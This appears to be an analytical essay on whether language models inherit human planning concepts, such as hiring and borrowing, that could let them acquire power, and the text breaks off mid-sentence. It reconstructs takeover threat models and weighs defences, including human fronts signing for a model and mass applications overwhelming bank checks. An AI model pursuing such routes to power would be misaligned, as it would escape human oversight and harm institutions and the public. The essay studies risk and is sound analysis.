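# Human-language concepts as ready-made planning steps for language models

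## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

People can make plans that run for years even though they can attend to only a few things at once, and language seems to be part of the reason. Phrases such as "raise money", "rent a shop" and "hire help" each stand for thousands of smaller actions, but a planner can treat each one as a single step. A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a large amount of human writing. If that writing contains these large steps, the model may learn them too. It could then plan far ahead, including how to gain money and influence, without having to work out which steps are worth considering. It may also be limited to the steps people have already thought of.

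### Russell's library of actions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains how language helps people plan in a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) headed "Discovering actions". He estimates that a doctorate takes about a trillion actions, counting actions as small as one command to a finger typing the application letter. Applying for a visa or buying a plane ticket may take millions of these actions, but nobody plans at that level, and people think of each task as one unit. Russell writes that they can do this because language and culture supply a "library" of such units, and because they know roughly how to carry them out. They can then combine units into bigger ones, such as a summer of archaeological research in a remote part of Nepal, which takes a dozen or so units to plan. Planning it from motor commands would be hopeless, since there are millions of them and many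 have results that nobody can foresee.

The library of ready-made steps grows over time. In 1910, someone who wanted to travel by plane had to do research, write letters and negotiate with the pioneers of aviation, without knowing how it would turn out, whereas today people can buy a ticket. Russell lists emailing, googling and ubering among the recent additions.

In 2019, Russell thought that existing algorithms could already build and carry out complex plans if they were given a set of large actions and knowledge of how each breaks down into smaller ones. They mainly lacked a method for building that set. His example is a robot that knows only that it can send currents to its motors. Engineers can train it to stand up by rewarding it when its head is far from the ground, but then the engineers have supplied the idea of standing up. Russell wanted the robot to find out for itself that standing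 up is useful because it makes walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls possible. He also wanted it to find other useful actions, including many that have no name in any language because no human has discovered them. He considered this ability the most important step still needed for human-level AI. A machine that had it could look further into the future than people can, and in a real conflict would anticipate and block their moves much as game programs did to Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go.

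Russell's subject was machines that make their own library. The claim examined here concerns machines that borrow ours.

### Steps, options and grounding

Suppose the owner of a small online shop decides to hire help. "Hire help" is an *abstract step*, a large action that the owner plans as one unit and carries out through many smaller ones. A *primitive action* is the smallest action an agent can take, such as a finger movement for the owner, or one click or one tool call (a request that the model sends to another program, such as a mail service) for a software agent. Abstract steps form a *hierarchy of steps*. "Hire help" may be part of "expand the business", and it includes "advertise the job", "interview" and "agree on pay". "Advertise the job" in turn includes "write the advertisement", and so on down to keystrokes.

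Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward, has a formal version of the abstract step called an *option*. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, define it by three components:

- I(s), which is 1 if the option may start in situation s and 0 if it may not;
- π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s while the option is running;
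- β(s), the probability that the option ends on reaching situation s.

For "hire help", I is 1 when the owner can pay wages and has work that someone else could do. The behaviour π covers advertising, interviewing and bargaining. β is 1 when somebody accepts the job or when the owner runs out of money or patience, since an option can end in failure. In more general versions, π may also choose other options, which creates the levels of the hierarchy.

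To plan with a step, an agent also has to know what the step is likely to lead to. A *step model* is a prediction of its outcome, its cost and how often it fails. Klissarov and colleagues split the formal version into two parts:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ_τ γ^τ · Pr(s′, τ | s, o)

R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ ]

Here o is the option, s the situation where it starts, s′ the situation where it ends and τ the time it takes. The r terms are the rewards or costs along the way, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later results count for less. As an invented example, suppose that time is measured in days, γ is 0.99 and advertising costs $50 a day. Seven searches in ten end after 20 days with a worker, and the owner gives up on the other three after 40 days. The model then gives "has a worker" a weight of 0.7 × 0.99²⁰, about 0.57, and "still has no worker" a weight of 0.3 × 0.99⁴⁰, about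 0.20. (The two add up to less than 1 because γ reduces the weight of later results.) The expected cost is about $1,130. With these three numbers the owner can compare hiring with working nights or buying a packing machine, without imagining any of the interviews. If only three searches in ten actually succeed, the plan may be a bad one, even though its wording is the same.

*Grounding* means connecting a named step to actions the agent can carry out in its current situation. The robot system SayCan is a well-known attempt at this. According to *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), SayCan combines a language model's scores with learned affordances, which are estimates of what the robot can do at that moment. A step has to score well on both. In the shop example, a model might rate "hire help" as the obvious next step even though the agent it controls has no bank account and no legal standing to sign a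 contract.

*Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) makes grounding part of each step. An action in its system, Ada, has a name, slots for the things it applies to, the conditions it requires, the effects it should have, and a low-level routine meant to produce those effects. Given the task of bringing a hot egg to the table, the language model proposes an action called "heat-object" and defines it. The system then tries plans that contain the action, and keeps it only if it has appeared in enough plans and its routine has worked in a large enough share of them. Someone could give "hire help" the same form, with slots for the person, the work and the wage, but testing it would take weeks and depend on what other people choose to do.

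The *discovery problem* is the problem of finding useful abstract steps, rather than planning with steps already given. Wong and colleagues call it the central bottleneck in hierarchical planning, and several formal versions of it are computationally hard.

### How text could carry the steps

A few pages before the passage on actions, Russell gives an argument that helps explain why reading might help. Much human knowledge, he points out, lies in the concepts that a language makes available. "Copper" is a useful word because many general laws apply to copper. He invents the word "arglebarglium" for an equally large collection of atoms picked at random from the universe, about which there is essentially nothing to say. A creature whose language consisted of such words could never learn to predict its world. The argument also applies to verbs. "Hire" has survived as a word because a good deal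 is true of hiring in general: it takes money, finding someone takes time, and the person may turn out to be unsuitable.

Learning all this helps a model predict text. Suppose a couple in a story have some savings and more customers than they can serve. To predict the next sentence well, the model must give some probability to their hiring someone, and less if the savings are gone. To predict the next chapter, it helps to have learned that new staff need training and sometimes leave. Manuals explain how to break hiring into smaller steps, contracts and court records show how it goes wrong, and memoirs show what people use it for. So text could supply a step's name, its place in the hierarchy, the conditions under which it starts and ends, and a rough step model. The step model is probably the weakest of these. People write more often about a hire that made a company successful than about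 a job advertisement nobody answered, so failure rates in text may not match real ones.

*Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar argument about how children learn. It argues that language "pre-packages abstraction" by giving the infant a ready-made way of dividing the world into objects and relations. The paper reports an experiment by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which agents had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Agents that also had to describe the object in front of them during training did better, even though the final test involved no language. This is good evidence that words can shape what a machine learns, but the words described objects, and the task required no planning. The paper also argues that concepts built on language arguably rest on a lower layer of bodily know-how, which animals without language have too.

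That missing layer is a serious gap for a robot. It may matter less for an agent that works through a computer, because most of hiring someone online is writing the advertisement, the replies, and the offer. In that task, the words are close to being the primitive actions. The agent still lacks things outside the text, such as money, an identity, and a way to tell whether an applicant is real.

There is also evidence that the content of training text affects how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what its models read about AI systems in the first, largest phase of training. Discussion of misbehaving AIs could make the finished model behave worse, while extra invented examples of AIs acting well in high-stakes situations made it behave better. The effects lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. These results are about how a model tends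 to behave, and they don't show whether it can use what it reads as a step in a plan.

In 2019, Russell did not think machines could read well enough to do this. He wrote that a machine that truly understood language could skip tens of thousands of years of learning by more than a hundred billion people. But IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, could only extract simple facts from clear statements. He saw the difficulty as circular, because reading requires knowledge and knowledge comes largely from reading. From 2010 to 2018, the NELL project at Carnegie Mellon University tried to overcome this with a program that read the web. The program collected over 120 million beliefs, including that Nepal is also known as the United States, but marked only 3 percent of them as confident. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still called the understanding of language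 systems "brittle and often parrot-like" and counted decision-making over long timescales among the breakthroughs to come.

Since then, language models have become good enough at reading that researchers, including Wong and colleagues, use them as a source of steps. Klissarov and colleagues devote part of their survey to such methods. These methods assume that the model's training covered the environment in question, which Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true.

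### Power, and the three parts of the claim

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. The usual means are money, labour, information, position and influence, and one can be exchanged for another. In hiring, for example, an employer gives up money and gains a say over how someone else spends the day. *Human-style power acquisition* means gaining power by routes that people already use and describe, such as earning, borrowing, hiring, persuading and forming alliances. Human language has many concepts for these routes because people have long written about them, but these concepts have never been enough to give one person control over everyone.

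The definition concerns a machine's ability, not whether it would want power. That depends partly on instrumental convergence, the disputed thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. Ability and motivation are still connected. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts that systems that plan strategically for problematic objectives would by default have incentives to seek power, provided the models they plan with let them recognise that power would help. A system that has read a great deal about how people get ahead may meet that condition early.

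No paper or forum post appears to state the whole claim about power. Work on robots, learning and AI risk covers its parts separately, and they are best assessed one at a time because some could be true and others false.

*Supply* is the claim that human text gives language models planning steps. A model might learn only the names of the steps. It might also learn a workable hierarchy of them, or even how to predict each step's results well enough to choose between steps. A model's ability to list the stages of hiring someone is very little evidence that it has learned more than the names.

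*Sufficiency* is the claim that this inheritance removes the discovery problem for human-style power acquisition, so that a model with limited computation could gain power in the ways people do. This could save a lot of experience and computation. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding the structure of a problem can take more of both than solving it without any structure, and they suggest reusing existing knowledge to reduce the amount needed. But a model that knows it should hire help still has to find someone, judge them, pay them and notice when the work is bad. Rival employers know the same steps, so knowing them gives nobody an advantage by itself. To gain on its rivals, the model would have to carry out the steps better, faster, more cheaply or in more places at once.

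*Ceiling* is the claim that the inheritance confines models to strategies that humans have named. Judging it requires some care about what counts as new, and there are at least three ways for a strategy to be so:

- *Revaluation* takes a known step and judges it differently. Everyone in a trade may believe that hiring beginners is a waste of money, and an agent may find that for its purposes it is the best use of money there is.
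- *Recombination* puts known steps together in a new way. An agent might hire its rival's best customers as advisers and then borrow money on the strength of their names.
- An *unnamed step* is one that no human language has a word for. Russell's undiscovered actions are of this kind.

A model confined to human words can still revalue and recombine them in many ways. With 50 named steps, there are 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, possible 12-step plans. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but people have tried only a minute fraction, and some of the rest may be very good. So the ceiling claim is much more plausible about unnamed steps than about strategies in general. The formal point behind it is also about steps. Klissarov and colleagues note that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may exclude the best behaviour. In their example, a door sticks and opens only with an unusual push and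 jiggle, which a ready-made skill for opening doors does not include. An agent that can also use primitive actions avoids this restriction, but when it uses them it can no longer plan as far ahead as it could with large steps.

Writers on AI risk seldom specify which kind of novelty they mean. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that AI systems with misaligned goals would seek power more directly after deployment, "possibly via novel strategies", a phrase that could cover any of the three kinds. A commenter on the forum post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) takes its author to believe that imitation learning, meaning training on what people have done, will not lead to far-off discoveries, and asks why not. One reason to doubt that belief is that text records the world as well as the writer's ideas. A model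 that learns to predict the reported results of experiments or business ventures may therefore learn regularities that none of the writers noticed.

The boundary between the kinds also changes over time. In 1910, flying somewhere as a passenger meant combining research, letters and bargaining; once enough people had done it, it became a single step with a name. A model could likewise label a sequence that works and use the label in later plans. Unnamed steps are hard to recognise from outside because almost anything a machine does can be described afterwards in ordinary words. A step counts as unnamed if the words that existed beforehand would not have let a planner consider it as one unit.

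## What a ready-made set of steps saves a planner, and what it leaves out

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need abstract steps. Primitive actions are enough to describe the best possible behaviour, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, and such an agent could compare every possibility and choose the best. Real agents have limited computing power. According to *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), a paper on learning abstract steps called options, good options are those that let an agent learn and plan faster, and they mainly help agents that are short of computing time. The value of a ready-made set of steps therefore depends on how much computation it saves and how much it leaves to do.

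### How much the names save

If a task takes 1,000 primitive actions and the agent has ten choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search without some idea of which are promising.

Now suppose that the task divides neatly. Ten large steps make up the whole plan, ten medium steps make up each large one, and ten primitive actions make up each medium one. The planner knows 50 names for large steps and 50 for medium ones. It has to find:

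- one plan of ten large steps, with 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁷;
- ten plans of ten medium steps, one for each large step, with 10 × 50¹⁰ sequences in all, or about 10¹⁸;
- a hundred plans of ten primitive actions, one for each medium step, with 100 × 10¹⁰ sequences in all, or 10¹².

The total is about 10¹⁸. If the planner has names only for the large steps, it has to build each one out of 100 primitive actions, and ten searches through 10¹⁰⁰ sequences each add up to 10¹⁰¹. Someone who has the words "rent a shop" and "hire help", but no words for the parts of either, has avoided most of the original search but is still far from a plan. The vocabulary also has to include steps small enough to act on. Human languages have words for both large and small steps, from "emigrate" to "knock".

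A planner can add the counts together only if the sub-plans are independent, meaning that it can settle each one without looking at the others. How the shop owner words an advertisement has little to do with how she packs the orders, but if she spends her savings on a lease, her plan for hiring has to change. When sub-plans interact, the counts multiply. If all ten medium-level plans depend on one another, the planner has to choose all 100 medium steps together, from 50¹⁰⁰ or about 10¹⁷⁰ sequences. If they interact only in separate pairs, the count is about 5 × 10³⁴. Sub-plans often interact through money because they all draw on the same account. People restore some independence with budgets, deadlines and contracts, which also appear in the text that language models learn from. Once the owner has set aside $2,000 for wages, she can plan the hiring without thinking about the lease.

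Even 10¹⁸ plans would take a computer more than 30 years to check at a billion a second. The names help far more if they come with some sense of what usually follows what, since most of the 50 make no sense at any given point. Interviewing, for example, makes no sense before advertising. If the usual order leaves three sensible names at each point, a ten-step plan has only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, and the eleven upper plans together have about 650,000. Almost all the remaining work is then at the bottom, in the 10¹² sequences of primitive actions.

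Real planners work backwards from the goal, reuse partial results and abandon plans that start badly, instead of listing every plan. These counts therefore measure how much structure the names provide, but they are a poor guide to running time.

### Choosing the best steps can be harder than planning

A planner without a vocabulary could try to compute its own. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies how hard that is when the planner already has a complete map of its environment. The planner uses value iteration, which repeatedly goes over all situations and updates how good each one is from how good its neighbours are. Each pass carries the effect of a reward back by one action, or by the whole length of an option if one is available. The paper considers how to find the smallest set of options that lets planning finish within a fixed number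 of passes, and how to find the set of a given size that lets it finish in the fewest passes.

Both problems are NP-hard, even if every action has a certain result. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses set cover, which is known to be NP-hard. Suppose each village has roads to certain bus stops, and the trip from any stop to the city takes two more stages. Every village is then three stages from the city. A direct line from a stop to the city brings every village with a road to that stop within two stages. Finding the fewest direct lines that do this for all the villages means finding the fewest stops that together serve every village, which is set cover.

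Choosing the ideal shortcuts takes more computation than planning without them. Finding the best route from every village is easier, because the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the map. Jinnai and colleagues offer an approximate method for choosing these shortcuts, or options. In environments without chance, it needs at most about log n times the smallest possible number of options, where n is the size of the problem. But they say it takes more computation than solving the original problem, so it is useful for judging other methods. When actions have uncertain results, no fast method can guarantee much better than keeping every candidate, under standard assumptions.

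Klissarov and colleagues list similar hardness results for other goals, such as finding options that help an agent visit every situation quickly or learn future tasks from less experience. All of these results concern finding the best possible set in the worst case. An agent needs only a decent set for the problems it faces, which may be much easier to find but is still difficult in practice. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) explain in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that existing methods usually define an option by the entire situation it should bring about. Such an option works only in a narrow region, and the agent ends up with so many options that they overwhelm it. Their method picks out the few features that matter for each goal. Words already do this. "Hire help", for example, has succeeded if someone now works in the shop, whatever the weather or the colour of the walls.

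A model that takes its steps from language therefore skips a search that is hard in theory and in practice, because earlier generations have already kept the useful chunks and dropped the others. They never found the best set, and the model still has to choose among the steps they kept. Jinnai and colleagues also prove that picking the best few options from a given collection is NP-hard. English has thousands of verbs, and a planner that considered all of them at every point would have too many options to search. Text helps narrow the choice, since accounts of opening a shop use some verbs often and others never.

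### When the steps do not fit

A vocabulary that exists before the task may be wrong for it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), who introduced options, deliberately took no position on what they called the macro-utility problem, roughly the question of which large steps are worth having. Each extra step adds a choice at every point. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), keeping primitive actions alongside options gives an agent more possibilities to search, which can hurt its learning, so it is often wise to leave it only the options.

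Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, put numbers on this for environments without chance where the only reward is for reaching the goal. They measure the difficulty of learning from experience already gathered as

|A| × E[d(s)]

where |A| is the number of actions to choose from and d(s) is the length of the shortest solution from situation s, averaged over situations. They measure the difficulty of exploration by E[−log q(s)], where q(s) is the probability that random choices reach the goal from s. With a single working sequence and no early stopping, q is (1/|A|) to the power d. For the task of 1,000 actions, suppose the agent gets 50 extra steps that it can already carry out, each lasting 100 actions:

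| Choices at each point | Shortest solution | Learning difficulty | Chance that random choices succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 primitive actions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| The same, plus 50 steps that fit the task | 10 | 600 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| The same, plus 50 steps that do not fit | 1,000 | 60,000 | about 1 in 10¹⁷⁷⁸ |

Steps that fit make learning about 17 times easier and exploration easier by a vastly larger factor, while steps that don't fit make both harder. Li and colleagues likewise found that skills generally help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience.

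Whether steps fit a task depends on how compressible its solutions are, that is, on whether the same chunks turn up in many of them. Li and colleagues prove limits on how much skills can help when solutions are hard to compress. They also prove that in some environments, repeating a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the situation makes the task harder. Their measures closely tracked how much experience four learning algorithms needed on four small problems, including the 8-puzzle and a 2×2 Rubik's cube, with 32 different sets of actions for each problem. They also note that most of the major successes of reinforcement learning did not use skills. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017), however, gives simple cases in which an agent with suitable options provably loses much less reward while learning than one with only primitive actions.

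Verbs like "hire" probably compress human tasks well, but they suit the constraints people face. Hiring makes sense for a business owner with only 24 hours in her day. A program that can run a second copy of itself may have a more efficient way to get more work done, one that people have rarely written about.

Ready-made steps can slow learning even when they are correct. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with a reward at one spot in the last room. In addition to its ordinary moves, one agent had four ready-made steps, each of which took it by the best route to one of the doorways, the obvious landmarks. It learned more slowly than an agent with only the ordinary moves. Neither agent knew at first where the reward was, so both chose at random, and each doorway step took the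 first agent back to a doorway at least five moves from the goal. About half its choices were doorway steps, so it had roughly a one in thirty chance of making even five ordinary moves in a row, and those moves also had to go the right way.

Jong and colleagues fixed this by limiting when and where agents could use the steps. An agent that received them after 20 attempts improved quickly, as did one that could not use them in the last room. An agent that had only the doorway steps outside the last room and only ordinary moves inside it learned very quickly, because it had far fewer situations to learn about.

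They also tried a cautious learner, which assumes that anything untried is excellent and so has to test everything. They gave it a step that took the best route to the goal. It learned no faster, because it still had to check that each alternative was worse. A ready-made step speeds up an agent like this only if the agent has a reason to trust it and skip the tests.

These agents knew nothing about when a doorway was worth visiting. A language model has read a great deal about when people hire, so the result applies to it only where that knowledge is wrong or missing. Other work suggests that knowing which steps are possible matters as much as having the steps. In *The Paradox of Choice* (2022), agents in simulated grids and robot tasks learned faster and ended up performing better when they considered only the options they could use at that moment.

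### What text supplies for each part of a step

Klissarov and colleagues distinguish an option from its identifier, the label that picks it out. A label may be a number, a piece of code or a phrase such as "hire help". The option's three components also need a source.

Text supplies many labels for steps and usually gets their general order right, though it may do worse for a particular task. Wong and colleagues asked a language model to break tasks down, but they used its answers mainly to collect the names of possible steps. They had a conventional planning program put the steps in order, which they found more accurate and efficient than following the model's own sequence. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (February 2025), Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues likewise valued language models for their general knowledge but found them unreliable on long plans. Models have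 improved a great deal since then.

Text also describes the usual starting conditions for hiring, but not whether the account has enough money in it this morning. The agent has to look and recognise what it sees. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their system a fixed list of features, such as whether an egg is cold, and a ready-made way to detect them in the environment.

The largest gap in a ready-made set of steps is the behaviour that carries out each step. Klissarov and colleagues think the key to turning a language model's knowledge into a working agent is learning the options that carry out its sub-goals. Wong and colleagues' system, Ada, had to learn the behaviour by trial in its environment. Jong and colleagues gave one of their agents the doorways as goals without the skill of reaching them, and it did much worse than plain learning. They attributed most of the shortfall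 to the same trips back to the doorways, so the experiment doesn't show how much the missing skill contributed. The gap is smaller for work that is mostly writing.

Text is clear about when a step has succeeded, but it is less useful for deciding when to give up or for noticing that an applicant who accepted an offer has disappeared.

The step model has weaknesses besides the shortage of failure stories. Prices and delays go out of date, and published failure rates are averages over human employers. A bank's approval rate for small firms is little use for predicting whether it will lend to a program that cannot legally sign for a loan. Jinnai and colleagues assume that the planner is simply given the model of every option, but an agent that takes its steps from text gets only a rough model of each.

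### How errors add up

If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each independently works 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step works 99 percent of the time, the plan works about 90 percent of the time. With 100 steps, as at the medium level of the example above, a plan whose steps each work 99 percent of the time works only about 37 percent of the time. Each step would have to work 99.9 percent of the time for that plan to work about 90 percent of the time.

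The calculation assumes that the agent gets one try at each step. If the agent can notice a failure and try again from where it started, a step with a 90 percent chance of success rises to 99 percent, because it now fails only if both tries fail. One retry per step therefore raises the ten-step plan's chance of success from 35 percent to 90 percent. For this to work, the agent has to detect the failure, the failure has to do little damage, and the second try has to be as likely to succeed as the first. These conditions hold fairly well when nobody answers a job advertisement, but not when an employee steals the money in the till.

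Mistaken success rates cause a different problem because they affect which plan the agent picks. Suppose that a ten-step plan would earn $30,000 and a three-step plan $10,000 if every step succeeded, and that the agent believes each step works 90 percent of the time. It values the long plan at about $10,500 and the short one at about $7,300, so it picks the long one. If the true rate is 70 percent, the long plan is worth about $850 and the short one about $3,400. A planner that takes its rates from success stories may well favor plans that are too long.

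Large steps can also reduce this problem. Klissarov and colleagues note that a model of a long behaviour covers the same stretch of time in fewer predictions, so less error builds up. An owner who knows that four in ten of her past searches produced a good worker can use that figure instead of multiplying guesses about advertising, interviewing and bargaining. But the figure has to come from her own records or those of people in much the same position.

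### What a planner can express and what it can find

Human words limit which strategies a model can carry out only if the model has lost its primitive actions, as the example of the sticking door showed. An agent with a keyboard, a browser and tool calls still has those actions, and anything that anyone could do through a computer is some sequence of them. In principle, the agent can therefore carry out any strategy of that kind, even one with no name.

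The claim might also mean that the agent could carry out such a strategy but would never find it, which is much harder to dismiss. If an unnamed step takes ten primitive actions, with ten choices for each, there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences, and a program with a good simulator could try them all. If it takes 100 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰. One gap of this size in the vocabulary is nearly as bad as having no medium-sized words at all. In the earlier example, if the planner can break nine of the ten large steps into named parts but has to build the tenth from primitive actions, it still has about 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to search, compared with 10¹⁰¹ when none of the steps has named parts. The search becomes manageable only if the agent can tell from partial successes that it is getting closer, or if the missing step is a combination of smaller steps that have names.

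A planner that considers only named steps will find a fairly good plan quickly, but it will miss better ones that involve an unusual sequence of actions. *Options of Interest* (2020) found the same trade-off in a simulated agent that had 16 options in a maze. When the agent had fewer options to choose from at each decision, it learned faster, but its final behaviour was worse.

A set of 50 named steps still allows about 10¹⁷ ten-step plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about three years to score them all. Its scores would be only as accurate as its models of the steps, and testing a single plan in the real world can take a year.

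## Arguments about whether named steps are enough to gain power

Ready-made steps save computation on any long task. They are enough to gain power only if they are also good steps for that purpose and work in a world with rivals and regulators.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument below is a reconstruction, although other writers defend some of its premises.

1. Some steps help with a very wide range of ends, such as getting money, allies, information or staff.
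2. People most need words for the steps they use most, so a human vocabulary is rich in means to power.
3. Institutions such as banks, labour markets and company registers have turned many of these steps into short procedures.
4. A planner that can look only a few steps ahead can therefore string some of them together and repeat the sequence.
5. A language model has learned these steps from text and can carry them out.
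6. So a language model with limited computation can gain power in the ways people do.

The first premise is a version of instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom called a goal convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources or information. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a version of the thesis for an idealised agent. The proof covers money and computing power if they make the agent better at whatever it sets out to do.

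The second premise is part of the reconstruction. Russell's argument about the word "copper" comes closest to it. But vocabulary reflects how often people do something, and people borrow money for a house far more often than they take over a company. Specialists do have terms for the rarer moves, such as "proxy fight" (an attempt to win control of a company by persuading its shareholders to vote out the directors), and language models are trained on specialists' writing too. The harder problem is that someone with an unusually good way of making money has a reason to keep it secret, so the written record probably covers common methods better than the most profitable ones.

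Russell's airline ticket is an example of the third premise, and company law is another. Before 1844, people in Britain generally needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament to found a company with its own legal identity. Today they fill in a form and pay a small fee.

Some support for the fourth premise comes from sceptics. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, gives examples of what planning a takeover might require. An AI might have to set up many companies to earn money, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing. Each of these steps has an ordinary name, although none is easy. One commenter under a forum copy of the essay reported the view that most of what looks like sophisticated long-term behaviour consists of short pieces of thinking, such as revising a plan, applied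 over and over.

Repetition matters because it can take the place of planning far ahead. Suppose an agent starts a small business with $10,000, earns 10 percent a month after costs, and reinvests all the profit. It would have about $3 million after five years without ever planning more than a month ahead. A real business would run out of customers long before that, and the agent would then need a different plan, but it would already have a good deal of money to spend on finding one.

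Experiments are needed to test the fifth premise, that models can carry out the steps, but the objections to the other premises can be stated without them.

### Institutions can refuse

Borrowing money takes the borrower only a few steps because the bank has already collected deposits and hired people to judge risks, and it can go to court to recover its money. But the bank can also refuse the loan. In terms of options, an institution makes the behaviour much shorter but decides where the option may start. A planner that knows every step of a loan application may still never be in a situation where "borrow" is available.

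An applicant refused by one bank can try others. If each of 20 lenders independently approved 5 percent of such applications, someone who applied to all of them would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one approval. But lenders consult the same credit records, so an applicant refused by one is likely to be refused by the next.

A better reply is that a person or company can apply and sign the contract, then let a model do the work. If the arrangement is profitable, people will volunteer. Banks, landlords and suppliers also want customers, and most of their checks are about whether they will be paid. The model would then depend on whoever signed, who could take the money or end the arrangement. An employee who runs a business for an absent owner is in a similar position, and some such employees have a lot of influence.

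Institutions may also hand over power voluntarily. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely at the top. They doubt that corporate boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive, because people already disagree about whether human chief executives are doing well. The case for delegating is stronger at lower levels, where a manager can check whether software works or an advertisement brings in customers. One commenter on their essay describes a future in which firms delegate such tasks across the whole economy until AI systems run a large part of it. This would not require any AI system to persuade a board to hand over a company.

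The objection therefore weakens the third premise without refuting it. Institutions remove much of the planning an agent would have to do, but the agent also needs their permission, which it cannot get by reading.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and he called the knowledge they can't put into words tacit. He pointed out that cyclists keep their balance by turning the handlebars according to a rule that physicists can write down. Few cyclists know the rule, and memorising it would not enable anyone to ride. Much of the skill of gaining power may also be tacit. An experienced shop owner may sense that an applicant will leave within a month, or that a supplier who says "final offer" will come down by another 5 percent, without being able to explain how she knows.

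If this is right, text gives a model the parts of "hire help" that people could put into words, but not the judgement that separates good employers from bad ones. Manuals likewise contain a lot of procedure because it is easier to put into words than judgement.

One reply is that a text can carry tacit knowledge that its writer could not have stated. A negotiator's emails record what she did at each point and what happened next, whether or not she could have explained why. A model that learns to predict thousands of such exchanges has to pick up some of the pattern. The amount of reading may also make up for some of the lack of practice. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, whereas a future model might train on a trillion. That is about 500,000 years of a worker's reading. (They give the figure as 5 million years,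 which appears to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

But the most useful records are often not public. Firms publish job advertisements but keep their notes on applicants private, so a model sees the advertisement more often than the reasoning behind the hiring decision. Some know-how concerns particular people, such as which of two partners makes the decisions, and general reading would not reveal it. A new employee learns such things over months in the job. A model could do the same if it kept a record of what it learned, but it would need time and opportunities to practise, and much of its knowledge would no longer be inherited from human writing.

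Many people with mediocre judgement run profitable businesses, so tacit knowledge is a stronger objection to the claim that a model could gain power as well as skilled people do than to the claim that it could gain some power.

### Known strategies meet known defences

People have learned to guard against the strategies they have named. Banks check new customers' identities because criminals open accounts in false names. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish price-fixing because buying up rivals or colluding with them is an old way to gain control of a market. A successful shop's rivals may copy its prices or open next door. A planner limited to human strategies would meet defences designed against them, whereas nobody could have prepared for an unnamed step.

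These defences have large gaps. Fraud continues despite the checks, and firms still become very large under competition law. For lawful steps such as selling and hiring, the main defence is competition, which reduces the profit but seldom removes it. Many defences also depend on the attacker having only a human's time and patience. A bank clerk can look closely at a few unusual applications a day, but not at ten thousand slightly different ones from copies of the same program.

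Defenders will also have AI. Barak and Edelman divide the traditional ways of dealing with bad actors into prevention, deterrence, and teaching people not to want to do harm. They think AI safety research has concentrated on the equivalent of teaching because researchers expect a powerful system to defeat the first two. Barak and Edelman are not convinced that it would. For example, people with AI tools might be able to build many more computer systems with mathematically proven security. Such a proof covers only what the designers included in their model of the system, so an attacker could still exploit a hardware fault or a careless employee.

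Deterrence is harder to apply to a program than to a person. Prison frightens people because they value their freedom, but a program may not value anything a court can take away, though its owner does. In the forum discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, one participant compares using a misaligned AI to employing a badly misaligned person or using shoddy accounting, both of which companies try to avoid because much of the harm would fall on them. Another replies that companies might train away the visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. People would then see the remaining failures as ordinary imperfections, just as one exposed fraud does not make them stop trusting everyone they know.

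### Would better long-term strategy help?

If rivals have the same steps and similar tools, a model might still win by choosing among the steps more cleverly over the long run. Barak and Edelman argue that this advantage would be smaller than many writers on AI risk expect. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone could build a system that plans over years. But they think that system should be compared with people who have AI helpers with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if others can judge its product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess the strategy until it has run its course.

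Their main reason is that skill helps less the further ahead one plans. Weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but further ahead their errors grow until even the best model does no better than those rules. If business and politics behave the same way, a planner that could work through enormous numbers of moves and countermoves would gain little, because events would soon take a course it hadn't considered.

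They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which cover men in a range of occupations:

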